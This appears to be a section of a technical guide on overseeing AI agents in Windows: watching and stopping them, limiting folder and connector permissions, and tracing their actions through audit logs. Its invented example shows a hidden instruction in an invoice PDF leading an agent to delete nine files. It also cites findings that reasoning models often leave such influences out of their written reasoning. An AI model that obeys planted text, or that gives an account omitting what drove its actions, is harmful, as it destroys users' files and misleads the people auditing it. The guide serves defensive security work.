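When an agent works on Maria's desktop, she can see the pointer move and take over the mouse if something looks wrong. Microsoft promises users "visibility into agent actions", but when the agent works in a parallel session, Maria can see what it does only if an app or Windows itself provides a view into that session.

The most basic view is the text output that MXC relays to the host app, whose developer decides how much of it to display. If the program prints a line for each invoice it moves, Maria can follow its progress. But the program writes this text itself, and a faulty or malicious program can report moves it never made, so Maria should also check the folder for anything important.

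The Windows taskbar is becoming a shared place to show what agents are doing. Microsoft added agents to it on 17 April 2026 in build 26200.8313, a test release in the Release Preview channel. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reports that users can hover over an app's icon to monitor or control its agent. The feature is optional, and other developers can connect their own agents. The example was Microsoft 365 Researcher, which compiles reports, so it shows little about how the taskbar would present an agent that clicks through apps in its own session.

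Microsoft has documented more direct control for Windows 365 for Agents, where an agent works on a PC in Microsoft's cloud. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026) describes how a user can take control during a task to make a decision or enter credentials, then hand it back. Developers can put a viewer for this in their own apps. In Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*, the command `takeControl()` requests the mouse and keyboard, and `releaseControl()` returns the viewer to watching only. The most recent request always takes precedence, so if Maria and Tom were both watching, Tom could take control while Maria was typing.

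Taking over the agent's session can also weaken the separation between Maria and her agent. If she signs in to her bank in the agent's browser, the agent may be able to use that sign-in after she hands back control, until she signs out or it expires. For sensitive accounts, it would be safer for her to do that step in her own session.

If an agent's programs stay open while it is paused, they may continue to hold locks on Maria's files. Files they haven't locked may change before the agent resumes, so it should read them again. On a cloud PC, waiting too long can end the session, for example when an agent waits for Maria's approval over a long lunch. The cloud PC then resets, and any unsaved work inside the session is lost. Microsoft therefore tells developers to send some sign of activity at least every 30 minutes while an agent waits for outside work, and to save progress outside the session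 at regular intervals.

To stop the agent in the workspace preview, Maria could close the Copilot conversation or quit Copilot from the system tray. For a session container, the host app makes the call that ends the session, so she needs the app to have a stop button and respond to it. If the app freezes, she may need Tom's help. Task Manager lets her end programs running under her own account, but Windows normally prevents a standard user from ending another account's programs. Larger organisations may also be able to intervene centrally, as the later section on administration explains.

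Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If Maria stops it after it has moved 25 of 40 invoices, the other 15 stay where they were. She can finish the job or reverse it more easily if the agent has kept a list of completed moves. She can't recall a payment reminder it has already emailed to a client.

How often an agent should ask for approval depends on which of its mistakes Maria can reverse. If it asked before each of the 40 moves, as Microsoft's goal of having users approve all actions would require, she would get little of her own work done and would probably start clicking "Allow" without reading. For coding agents that stay in the user's session, Microsoft suggests human confirmation for sensitive actions. The same approach would suit a background agent. Maria's could sort working copies without interrupting her, and ask before it emailed a client or replaced an original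 file.

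## Permissions: which files, apps and tools an agent account can reach

By the time Maria stops an agent, it may already have read or changed files it didn't need. The number of files it could have reached depends on the permissions its account had when the agent started.

An agent account's reach is the set of files it can open. Some of these are files whose ACLs grant access to the account's own SID. The rest are open to every authenticated user, which means nearly every account that can sign in to the machine. If G stands for the files granted to the agent's SID and A for the files open to all authenticated users, then:

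reach = G ∪ A

The symbol ∪ means that a file is included if it is in G, A or both. G contains the agent's own profile and any folders that Maria or an app has shared with the agent. A contains the public user profile (C:\Users\Public) and folders such as the accounting firm's C:\Clients. Microsoft confirms that agent accounts in the workspace preview could use everything in A. A may be smaller for session containers, because it is unclear which groups their accounts belong to.

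Least privilege sets two limits on this reach. If T is the set of files the task needs and O is the set Maria can open herself, then, leaving aside the agent's own working files:

T ⊆ reach ⊆ O

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". The agent can't finish the job if some of T is outside its reach, and it can open files that Maria can't if some of its reach is outside O. Within those limits, the reach should be as close to T as possible, and anything beyond T is excess.

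Maria can usually reduce G herself by sharing fewer folders. Reducing A normally requires an administrator, because it means changing permissions that also affect everyone else who uses the laptop.

### Why denying Maria access does not stop her agent

Suppose Tom keeps staff reviews in a folder on the laptop and wants everyone except Maria to be able to read them. He gives the folder an ACL with two entries, one denying Maria read access and one allowing it for everyone. When a program tries to read a file there, Windows checks the entries in order, normally with denials first, and stops once access is either granted or denied.

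| ACL entry | Request with Maria's token | Request with the agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Deny reading to Maria | Matches, so Windows refuses | Doesn't match, so Windows continues |
| Allow reading to Authenticated Users | Windows never gets this far | Matches, so Windows opens the file |

The agent's token contains the agent's SID and the SIDs of its groups, but not Maria's SID. Tom meant to keep the reviews from Maria, but his entry applies only to her account, so her agent could read them and summarise them for her if she asked.

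Tom could add a denial for the agent's SID, but an app can create a new agent account for every command, and he can't know those SIDs in advance. Denying access to a group that contains Maria fails for the same reason as denying it to her. Tom would do better to delete both entries and allow access only to a group of named people. Windows refuses any request that matches no entry, so every new agent account would start without access.

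Windows Latest reported during the preview that Microsoft uses ACLs to keep an agent account from exceeding the permissions of the user who enabled it. Microsoft's support page makes a weaker claim, stating the limit only as a principle. To enforce the limit in Tom's folder, Windows would have to check each request against Maria's rights as well as the agent's, and Microsoft's documentation for the preview describes no such check.

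Windows does make a double check for programs in process containers. Such a program's token carries both Maria's SID and a SID for the container, and Windows normally opens a file only if the ACL allows both. The program's access therefore stays within Maria's, and Tom's denial would work.

Sharing a folder raises a similar problem. The Windows component that adds the agent's SID to the folder's ACL has higher rights than the app that requests the change. If Maria can read a folder but not change it, the component should not give her agent write access. The published MXC code doesn't show whether the component enforces this limit.

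### Folders and apps in the workspace preview

In the workspace preview, an app such as Copilot could request access to six folders in Maria's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The permission let the agent read and change files in all six, and Maria couldn't limit it to certain folders or to reading only. If she had moved one of these folders to another drive, the permission applied to its new location.

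At first she could keep agents out of the folders only by having Tom switch off the whole feature. In December 2025, Microsoft added a settings page that let her choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" (the default) or "Never allow" for each agent.

All three options affect G but not A. An agent set to "Never allow" could still open C:\Clients if all authenticated users had access to it. Maria can check an agent's access to a folder in the Security tab of the folder's properties, because Microsoft says this access appears in the folder's access control settings.

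Windows Latest objected that the six folders are among the most personal places on a PC. They probably hold most of the documents Maria works on. The preview's grant left out the rest of her profile, including the hidden folder where her browser and mail program keep their data, such as saved sign-ins.

Microsoft's advice to install apps for particular users also relies on ACLs. Every ordinary account can run a program installed in C:\Program Files, but the agent can't run one installed in Maria's profile.

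Withholding an app from an agent account may not keep the agent from the app's data, which has its own permissions. PowerShell comes with Windows, so an agent without Excel may still be able to read a spreadsheet by writing a script. Many programs also keep data for the whole machine in C:\ProgramData, where ordinary accounts can read files by default. If the firm's accounting program keeps its books there and its maker hasn't restricted the folder, the agent can copy them without starting the program.

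### Twelve files in a folder of 4,000

Suppose Maria asks her agent to enter the amounts from 11 supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. The task needs 12 files, all in her Documents folder, but she gives the agent access to the whole folder, which holds 4,000. The agent can then reach 3,988 files it doesn't need, and access to the other five folders would add more. These numbers are invented.

The agent can open 4,000 files but needs only 12, so it has access to 3,988 files (99.7%) that it doesn't need.

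Counting files still understates the excess, because the agent can also write to all of them. It needs to read 12 files but write only to the spreadsheet, which makes 13 rights. The grant includes 4,000 read rights and 4,000 write rights, so 7,987 of the 8,000 are excess. If an invoice contains a malicious instruction, the extra read rights let the agent leak more files and the extra write rights let it destroy more. The extra write rights also let it destroy more files by mistake.

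To reduce this, Maria could create a folder for the job in her profile, outside the preview's six folders. She should not put it directly on drive C, where new folders are normally open to all authenticated users. She would then put copies of the 11 invoices in a subfolder that the agent can only read, and a copy of the spreadsheet in another that it can read and change.

The dedicated folder reduces G to what the task needs. But if C:\Clients holds 600 files that all authenticated users can read and change, the agent can read and change them too. Tom can block the agent from that folder by replacing the permission entry for authenticated users with one for a group that contains only Maria and himself.

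| Arrangement | Files the agent can read | Files it can change | Rights beyond the 13 it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Documents shared, C:\Clients closed | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,987 |
| Dedicated folder, C:\Clients open | 612 | 601 | 1,200 |
| Dedicated folder, C:\Clients closed | 12 | 1 | 0 |

To keep the excess at zero, Maria has to remove old invoices from the folder when she adds new ones. If she adds 11 next month and leaves the old ones there, the agent can read twice as many invoices as it needs. She should also copy files into the folder rather than move them, because a file moved within the same drive can keep its old folder's permissions.

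This arrangement was awkward to set up in the preview. Microsoft said agents could access "specific shared folders", but the settings page only let users set access for all six folders together. Maria would have had to choose "Never allow" and then add the agent account to the dedicated folder's ACL herself.

MXC suits the website agent described earlier better, because the app supplies separate lists of folders the agent can read and folders it can change. The policy would list the source files as read-write and the live server's configuration as read-only. *Microsoft Execution Containers* stresses that the policy stays outside the agent's control, so the agent can't add a folder to its own list.

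The developer still has to write the lists correctly. In June 2026, the example on Microsoft's project page gave a small Python program read-only access to the tools it needed, read-write access to temporary files, and 30 seconds to run. Microsoft warned on the same page that some policies MXC generated were "overly permissive", which it intended to correct before general release. On Windows, MXC could not yet exclude particular paths, so an app couldn't share Documents without Documents\Payroll and had to list each subfolder it needed instead. By 20 November, administrators in a private preview could set a folder to deny, read-only or read-write for process containers, according to Nair's *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (2026).

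"Read-only" and "read-write" access may also allow more than a user expects. Holmwood found that in one of the methods MXC uses for process containers, read-write access included permission to delete files and run programs. Read-only access also included permission to run programs, so an agent with read-only access to a folder of old installers might be able to run them.

Anthropic also recommends a dedicated folder in *Desktop and filesystem access*, its guide to one version of the Claude Desktop app. Users attach folders to a session, and the agent can then read, create and change files anywhere inside them. It runs code in a virtual machine. Administrators can limit which folders users may attach. Anthropic advises them to allow a work folder such as Documents/Claude rather than the user's home folder, which holds access keys for other computers and scripts that run when the user opens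 a command line.

Anthropic states that its agent can read and write every file in an attached read-write folder that the user's own operating-system account can. This keeps the agent's access within O, so a denial that names Maria would also apply to the agent. Because the agent can reach everything else in the folder, her choice of folder matters just as much. According to the guide, making a home folder read-only stops the agent from changing it in Cowork, the app's mode for general office work, but not in coding sessions.

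### How one permission spreads to everything below a folder

In the example, Maria could share all 4,000 files in Documents at once because a Windows folder can pass its ACL entries down to its contents. This is called inheritance. If someone adds an inheritable entry for the agent to Documents, Windows copies it to the ACLs of the files and subfolders below, and adds it to new files created there later. The agent will therefore have access to a contract that Maria saves there next week, unless someone has removed the agent's permission by then.

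If inheritance is switched off for a subfolder, a permission entry on the parent folder normally doesn't apply to it. Maria could switch off inheritance for Documents\Payroll to keep the agent out while sharing the rest of Documents, but Tom's later permission changes to the whole folder wouldn't apply to Payroll either.

Permissions set directly on a subfolder usually take precedence over inherited ones, even inherited denials. If Tom denies the agent access to Documents and an app then shares Documents\Invoices directly with the agent, the agent can open the invoices. Tom can't tell from the parent folder's ACL alone what the agent may do in a subfolder, so he should check the Effective Access tab in the subfolder's advanced security settings, which shows a given account's resulting permissions.

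Sharing a folder higher in the directory tree has more serious consequences. If an app shared all of drive C, the agent's permission could spread to other people's folders, installed programs and Windows itself. A misled agent with write permission there could alter a program that Tom later runs as administrator, and the altered program would run with Tom's rights. Some folders on the drive have inheritance switched off, which would limit the spread, but relying on that would be unwise. The MXC developers described the result as "catastrophic" in a source code comment.

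The same comment, which Holmwood quotes, calls MXC's filter for whole drives and system folders an emergency mitigation. It says that the proper fix belongs in Windows and that the developers should delete the filter once Windows includes that fix.

Microsoft is not known to have announced this fix or a replacement for the filter. It may have made either change without much publicity, since MXC became generally available in October 2026, four months after Holmwood's analysis. Until Microsoft confirms a change, developers should keep their lists of folders short and not rely on the filter to correct them. Tom can check the Security tab of drive C for accounts he doesn't recognise.

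### Connectors and shared consent

Agents can also use MCP connectors to reach data that the laptop's ACLs don't control. For example, a mail connector might have its own sign-in to the firm's mail server. When the agent uses the connector to search Maria's inbox, the server controls which messages it gets.

Windows Latest described MCP as a central point where Windows can check which tools an agent may use and log what it does. This applies only to requests that go through a connector. An agent can open a file with a script or click through an app without one, so file permissions still matter.

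Windows keeps a registry of connectors that agents can find and use. At the Ignite conference, Microsoft (2025) said this registry would list only properly packaged and signed connectors that declared the capabilities they needed. Developers could relax these checks on their own machines for testing. According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation from June 2026, a connector's packaging also determined where it ran.

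| Type of connector | Where it runs | Access to Maria's files |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with Windows | In the agent session, under an agent account | Only with her consent |
| Registered through an MSIX package, a Windows format for installing apps | In the agent session, under an agent account | Only with her consent |
| MCP bundle or other unpackaged program | Outside the agent session, with protections reduced for testing | Whatever her account can open, if it runs in her session |

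To run in the agent session, a connector had to be an .exe program with a package identity, which lets Windows recognise the app it belongs to. A Python script would not qualify without changes. The developer also had to supply a description that included the connector's tools. Packaged connectors always ran in the agent session, so a developer who wanted a connector to run in the user's session had to distribute it unpackaged.

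These rules govern a connector's form and do little to ensure its quality. A signature helps to establish who published a program and whether anyone has changed it since, but a signed connector can still have a serious fault. An unpackaged connector could be well written and still let the agent bypass its own permissions. If the connector runs as Maria and offers a tool that reads any file, the agent can use it to read the client list. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the connector in place of Hardy's compiler.

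A connector in the agent session has no access to Maria's files at first. Its developer declares in the package which of her personal folders it might need. When a host app uses the connector, Windows asks Maria whether to grant access. Her answer applies to the host app and to every connector that app uses.

Suppose her assistant app uses eight connectors, and only the one that reads invoices needs Documents. When she approves its request, all eight can read her documents. If she later approves Pictures for a photo connector, all eight can open both folders, because the connectors share every permission granted to any of them. According to Microsoft's wording of the rule, a connector she adds next month would have the same access.

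The documentation doesn't explain why consent works this way. A likely reason is that ACLs apply to accounts, not to the individual programs running under them. If all the connectors of one host app share an agent account, an entry that gives the invoice reader access also gives the currency converter access. Giving each connector its own account would solve this, but would mean more accounts to create and clean up, and more prompts for Maria.

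Even separate permissions wouldn't completely isolate the connectors from each other. The host app passes information between them, so it could receive the text of an invoice from one connector and include it in a question to the currency converter, which would then have the text without opening the file.

Until consent becomes more specific, Maria should assume that even the connector she trusts least can read every folder she has shared with its host app. In the agent's settings, she can enable only the connectors it needs. For confidential work, she could use a second host app with very few connectors and keep extras such as the currency converter in the first.

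### Finding out which permissions an agent needs

Developers who want to give an agent only the access it needs may find those needs harder to identify than an ordinary program's, because an agent may approach the same task differently each time. If the policy is too strict, the agent stops when it can't open a file or use a service. Clubic reported in October 2026 that MXC has three modes to help developers adjust their policies.

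| Mode | What happens to an operation the policy doesn't allow | Does MXC record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | MXC blocks it | No report |
| Learning | MXC blocks it | Yes, in a JSON report |
| Permissive | MXC lets it through, unless another Windows protection stops it | Yes |

Permissive mode is useful for a first attempt because the agent can complete the whole task and show everything it tries to open. But it removes MXC's protection, so the developer should use invented invoices on a test machine. In learning mode, the agent may give up at the first refusal, and the developer then has to correct the policy and rerun the task to find the next one. Learning mode is safer when the policy is already nearly right.

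Learning mode's report shows administrators what the agent tried to do, though Exame describes it as showing what the agent needed. Suppose the report lists 60 files: the 12 from the task, 30 that belong to Python, and 18 others in Maria's Documents folder that the agent opened while looking for the invoices. A developer who copies all 60 into the policy gives the agent lasting access to those 18 files. The agent might also have opened them because a document misled it. Someone has to review the report and decide which entries the task requires.

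A report from a single run will probably be incomplete, because the agent might use one program to read the invoices today and another tomorrow. The developer should repeat the task with different documents, including damaged ones, before switching to enforcement. Even then, an occasional refusal doesn't necessarily mean the policy should allow access to another folder, because the agent may be able to finish the job another way.

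As of October 2026, MXC didn't produce these reports for session containers. One workaround is to test the task in a process container first and use that report as a draft, since both types use the same policy format. The results won't carry over exactly, because a process container can use programs and settings in Maria's profile if the policy allows it. Windows can also log failed attempts to open files if an administrator turns this on and chooses the folders to watch.

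### How often people simply approve

A good policy reduces the number of prompts Maria sees, but she will still have to make some decisions, and a prompt protects her only if she sometimes says no. Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how often people approve agents' requests in Windows. The closest evidence is from *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), in which Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

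Most of the requests were probably reasonable, so the 93% approval rate doesn't mean that people approved them carelessly. It also doesn't measure how often people refuse requests they should refuse, which would be more useful to know. But if nearly every prompt should be approved, people have little reason to keep reading them carefully.

Research on older kinds of permission prompts suggests that many people ignore or misunderstand them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Android phones then showed a list of permissions before installing an app. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

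Warnings can work better than this. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about a website's encryption and 70% of Chrome's. Their response evidently depends a good deal on the warning and the situation.

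The folder prompt in the workspace preview seems more like the Android list than a malware warning. It appeared during normal work, usually for a good reason, and covered the same six folders whether the agent needed one invoice or everything. If Maria chose "Ask every time" and the agent made five requests a day, she would see about 100 prompts in a month of 20 working days. "Allow always" would spare her the prompts but leave 4,000 files open to the agent. With a dedicated folder, she chooses what the agent can see by copying files into it, so Windows doesn't need to show a prompt for each task.

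## Auditing: tracing an action to an agent, a person and a cause

Suppose Maria's agent has access only to the invoices it needs, and one morning nine of them are missing. Tom has to find out which account was used to delete them, on whose behalf, and what led to the deletion. Security staff call this attribution.

By itself, a separate agent account lets Tom identify only which account acted. If the deletion record contains the agent's SID, the program that deleted the invoices was not running under Maria's account. The SID doesn't show whether Maria, a colleague or a timer started the agent, or whether the agent carried out a request, misunderstood one or followed an instruction hidden in a PDF. Tom's next step depends on the cause. If Maria asked the agent to delete the old invoices, he has nothing to repair. If the instruction was hidden in a supplier's invoice, the same file may be on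 other people's laptops.

Microsoft claimed in June 2026 that Windows attributes all activity in a session container to the agent's identity, and that this allows "full auditability". The claim is plausible for tracing an action to an account, but a SID doesn't identify the person or the cause behind the action.

### Identities that a company's servers recognise

The firm's file server doesn't recognise a local agent account. To fetch an invoice from the server, the agent has to sign in with its own Entra identity or use authority that Maria delegates to it.

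If the agent has its own Entra identity, Tom grants it access to the supplier folder much as he would for a new employee. The server's log then names the agent, and Tom can block it without locking Maria out. But the agent's rights aren't tied to hers. If three bookkeepers share the agent and one of them handles payroll, the agent needs access to the payroll files and might show them to the other two. The log also wouldn't show which of the three had made a request.

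With delegated authority, the agent presents a token, a short-lived digital pass that Maria has approved and the server can verify. The server checks her permissions, so the agent can't open anything she can't. Most online services handle this through OAuth, a standard that lets an app use a person's account without learning the password. OAuth can also limit the token, for example to reading mail but not sending it.

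The identities a server can log depend on the token. A 2020 internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the token identifies only Maria, so the server can't tell her agent from her. In delegation, it identifies both, with Maria in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. If the invoice agent passes part of the job to another agent, a second `act` field can be nested inside the first, so the token lists the whole chain. Under the standard, the server considers only the most recent of these agents when it decides on access, and the earlier ones are included only for information.

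| How the agent signs in | What it can open on a company server | Whom the server's log can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent account only | Nothing that requires a company sign-in | Nobody in the company directory |
| Its own Entra identity | Whatever the firm grants the agent, which may exceed Maria's access | The agent |
| Maria's token without an actor | Whatever Maria can open, within the token's limits | Maria |
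| A delegated token with an actor | Whatever Maria can open, within the token's limits | Maria and the agent, if the server records both fields |

A delegated token with an actor field gives the best records and keeps the agent within Maria's rights. It requires more work, because every service the agent uses has to read that field and log it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design built on OAuth in which one token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. It also suggests translating a person's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that an auditor can inspect later. If Maria wrote "you may sort this month's invoices", the system would turn this into rules about particular folders and operations.

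Such a token would be good evidence of whom the agent worked for. It would show that Maria had let the agent manage invoices until Friday, but not that she wanted nine of them deleted. If the rules allowed deletion, the agent could use that permission whether it was following her request or a planted instruction.

### Agents that stay in the user's session

Coding agents often run in the user's session under the user's SID. Microsoft relies on tags to tell them apart from the user, but its developer page doesn't describe what a tag contains.

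The MXC source code suggests how a tag could work. In June 2026, Holmwood found that a process container built on AppContainer, an older Windows mechanism for restricting apps, gets its own SID, which begins with S-1-15-2. Windows derives this SID from the container's name, so a container with the same name always gets the same SID. MXC also adds a marker named AgenticAppContainer to the token. A security tool that inspects tokens could use either the SID or the marker to recognise an agent's program while it runs.

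A stable SID makes actions easier to attribute over time than they are with session containers, where every new account has a different SID. It also means two agents could share a SID if their developer gave both containers the same name.

These markers would not help much in the ordinary Windows security log, because its file-access record has fields for the user's SID, the sign-in and the program, but none for the container's SID or the AgenticAppContainer marker. If an agent in a process container deleted the invoices, Tom would see Maria's SID and perhaps python.exe. He would need newer monitoring software to see the AgenticAppContainer marker, and an agent whose maker hadn't adopted MXC might not have one.

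### What had shipped by December 2026

By early December 2026, Microsoft was giving Entra identities to many agents on other companies' platforms, but apparently still hadn't finished the Entra support that would distinguish Maria's actions from her agent's on a PC.

On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents on connected platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and Amazon's AgentCore, would automatically receive an Entra Agent ID. The rollout was due to finish in December. On some of these platforms, administrators can also see what an agent was asked, what it did, which models and tools it called, and whether it succeeded. These records come much closer to explaining an action than a SID does, but they don't cover agents that run outside those platforms, such as the one on Maria's laptop.

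Sources conflict on whether Entra identity support for local agents is already available. The same post mentions identity controls that help security teams restrict a risky local agent while the employee keeps working. Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) lists Entra identity support among the features that Windows had integrated. Yet on 25 November Microsoft's developer page still used the future tense: "Entra will help distinguish agent actions from human actions."

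The developer page is better evidence than a regional news summary of a conference, though some customers may have been testing the feature in a preview. Containment was further along than attribution by then, as Microsoft had described Intune's policies for MXC as "rolling out" in November. A company that needed to tell agents from employees on its PCs in December 2026 therefore had to rely mainly on local SIDs.

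### Nine deleted invoices

In an invented example, Maria asks her invoice app to enter 11 supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. The app starts a session container with write access to the invoice folder. One invoice, invoice-07.pdf, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to delete all invoices dated before November as duplicates. The agent follows the instruction and deletes nine files.

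Windows records security events in its Security log and gives each type of event a number. The event numbers and default settings below come from Microsoft's reference documentation for Windows auditing. The sequence assumes that Windows creates an ordinary local account for the agent and signs it in the usual way. Microsoft has not documented which events the closed component behind session containers produces, so Tom should test the sequence on his own machines before relying on it.

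| Time | Event | What the record contains | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | 4688, process created | The invoice app starts wxc-exec.exe under Maria's account | No |
| 10:00:02 | 4720, account created | The agent account's generated name and SID | Yes |
| 10:00:04 | 4624, successful logon | The agent's SID and a logon ID | Yes |
| 10:00:05 | 4688, process created | python.exe starts under the agent's account | No |
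| 10:01:40 | 4663, file accessed | python.exe reads invoice-07.pdf | No |
| 10:01:52 | 4688, process created | python.exe starts powershell.exe with a command to delete nine files | No |
| 10:01:53 | 4663 and 4660, nine of each | powershell.exe uses its right to delete, and the files go | No |
| 10:02:10 | 4634, logoff | The agent's SID and the same logon ID | Yes |
| 10:02:11 | 4726, account deleted | The agent account's name and SID | Yes |

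With the default settings, Tom would have only the records of the account's creation, sign-in, sign-off and deletion. He could tell from them that an unfamiliar account had existed for about two minutes, but he could not connect it to the invoices.

To get the other records, he has to change several settings before the incident. He turns on auditing of process creation and a separate policy that adds each program's command line to those records. For the files, he turns on file-system auditing and adds an auditing entry to the invoice folder that specifies whose actions Windows should record and which kinds. He can't enter the agent's SID because the account doesn't exist yet, so he has to choose a broad group such as Everyone. Windows then also records what Maria does in the folder.

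The logon ID links much of the sequence. Windows assigns this number to a sign-in and includes it in later records of what programs did under that sign-in. Tom can search for the logon ID recorded at 10:00:04 and find the Python program, the PowerShell command and the deletions, even if another agent was active at the same time.

Tom needs two records to confirm which file was deleted. Event 4663 gives the file's name and shows that a program used its right to delete. Renaming or moving a file requires the same right, so this event may also appear when no file was deleted. Event 4660 confirms that Windows deleted something but omits the name. Tom matches the two events by their handle ID, a number that identifies the program's connection to the open file.

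The log can also help answer the open question of how privileged an agent account is. By default, Windows records event 4672 when an account signs in with powerful rights, such as the right to impersonate other users. If Tom finds this event alongside the agent's sign-in, the agent's token has more privileges than an invoice agent should need.

It is harder to find out whom the agent acted for. The record of the account's creation shows which account requested it, but the Windows component that creates the account has higher rights than Maria's app, so the record probably shows a system account instead of Maria's. The first program in the agent's session may also trace back to a Windows component instead of the invoice app.

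Tom's best clue is that wxc-exec.exe started under Maria's account one second before the agent account appeared. In the June 2026 version of MXC, apps used this program to run containers. The link depends on timing, so it would be weaker if Tom had also started an agent in that second. Even a firm link would show only that the agent was started from Maria's account. She might have clicked a button, or the app might have started a scheduled job while she was away.

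### From a sequence to a cause

The records show that Python read invoice-07.pdf 12 seconds before it started PowerShell, so the file is worth examining. But the agent had also read the other ten invoices, and the log doesn't show what any of them contained.

The Windows log also lacks Maria's request, the agent's plan, the model's response and the tool call that turned the response into a command. It contains the PowerShell command only because the agent started a new program. If the Python program had deleted the files itself, Tom would see the deletions but no command.

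Tom should copy invoice-07.pdf at once, before anyone tidies the folder. A careful attacker would have the agent delete that file too, leaving only its name in the log. If the file survives, he can select all its text and find the hidden sentence.

The hidden sentence is the likely cause, but the agent might have deleted the files anyway, perhaps because Maria had asked it to remove duplicates. Tom could test this by giving copies of the invoices to the same agent on a test machine, ten times with the sentence and ten times without it. If the agent deleted files in eight runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence would be a convincing explanation. Tom would need Maria's exact request and the same version of the model, and the Windows log doesn't include either.

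An agent's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an app can save that text. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a hint added to a test question had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and a hint in a quiz differs from a command in an invoice. Still, the planted sentence in the invoice could have caused the agent's action even if the agent's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

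### Connecting the agent's log to the Windows log

To establish a cause, Tom therefore needs a log from the host app or the agent. For each action, the log should record the request, the documents sent to the model, the model's response, the tool call and its result. He then has to match these entries to the Windows records, which use different identifiers.

Timestamps alone may be enough to trace an action to one slow agent, but not when several agents perform many operations a second. The app can also record the process ID of each program it starts. Windows reuses these IDs after a program ends, so the app should record each program's start time with its ID.

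For session containers, the account name is another link, because it appears in both Windows events and MXC's log. If the host app stores that name with the provision ID and the task, Tom can trace a deletion record to Maria's request in a few steps.

The agent's log must outlive the agent account. If the agent writes the log to its own profile, the log may be lost when the account is removed, which in this example happens 18 seconds after the deletions. The host app should save the log in a protected place or send it to another computer.

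*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links an agent's actions to its exchanges with its model, without help from the agent's developer. The tool uses eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to read those exchanges where they are unencrypted and to record the programs and files the agent uses. It matches the two records, partly by time and by which process started which, and a second language model analyses the result. The paper reports that the tool could detect a prompt injection attack and slowed the system by less than 3%. This shows that outside observation can recover much of what the system log lacks, but the tool is for Linux, and the language model's analysis can be wrong.

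A different approach is to record the relationships from the start. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, describes where data came from and who handled it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends it to cover agents' prompts, model calls and responses as part of a longer workflow. In Tom's case, such a record would link the deletion to a particular model response, the response to a prompt containing invoice-07.pdf, and the agent to Maria, on whose behalf it acted. An investigator could start at a missing file and follow the links back.

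A provenance record still doesn't prove which part of a prompt led to an action. If all 11 invoices went to the model together, the record links the deletion to all of them equally. An app could narrow down the source by processing one invoice at a time, but this would require more calls to the model.

### Short-lived accounts and shared host apps

Tom may start his search a month after the agent account was removed. By then, Windows can no longer match the account's SID to a name, so Event Viewer, the program that displays the log, shows only the SID in the "Security ID" field. But most of the events in the example also store the account name as plain text, so Tom can still match the deletion to the account's creation.

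Windows generated the name, so it means little. A log could contain 200 such names after a busy week, one for each command an app ran. Tom needs a list that shows the app, person and task each account served. Only the host app has all of that information when it makes the request.

If an app creates a new account for each task, each SID identifies a single task. An app that keeps an account for several days creates fewer accounts, but all the tasks from those days share one SID. The logon ID distinguishes them only if the app starts a new session for each task.

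Several agents or connectors behind one host app cause a similar problem. If a currency converter and an invoice reader run under the same agent account, a deletion record has the same SID whichever one made the deletion. The program's name may show which one was responsible, because connectors in an agent session have to be separate .exe programs. But if both use PowerShell, Tom has to trace the process IDs back to the connector that started it.

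The host app may also run several agents inside a single program. For example, one might plan the work while another writes the commands. Windows records one process for both, so only the app's own log can distinguish them.

### How long the records last

A Security log on Windows 11 normally holds up to 20 MB, after which new records overwrite the oldest. At roughly 1 KB per record, it holds about 20,000 records. If Tom audits all 4,000 files in Maria's Documents folder, and an agent's daily search of the folder produces two records per file, the log gains about 8,000 records a day and covers less than three days. Detailed auditing therefore shortens the history unless Tom enlarges the log.

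The record of an agent account's creation would be among the first to disappear if the account existed for weeks. Tom could enlarge the log and audit only the folders that matter. He could also forward the records to another computer to protect them if the laptop failed or somebody stole it.

In larger organisations, Microsoft's security services are meant to do some of this collecting. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Defender, Microsoft's security software, and Purview, which governs company data, would monitor agents and keep an audit trail of their actions. A firm should check which agents and actions the trail covers before it discards its own records.

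How long to keep audit records depends on how late people tend to notice a problem. An accountant may not notice a missing invoice until the end of the quarter, so 90 days of deletion records would be reasonable for Maria's firm. The firm could keep screenshots for less time because they take up far more space.

### Prompts and screens contain other people's data

A log that could explain the deletion would contain Maria's request and the text of the invoices, including suppliers' bank details. If the agent works from screenshots, the log may also contain whatever was open on its desktop. The firm would then have a second copy of its confidential documents that the folder's permissions do not protect.

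Even the Windows events can expose secrets. Some programs accept passwords or access keys on the command line, and once Tom turns on command-line recording, Windows writes these to the Security log, where anyone with the right to read it can see them.

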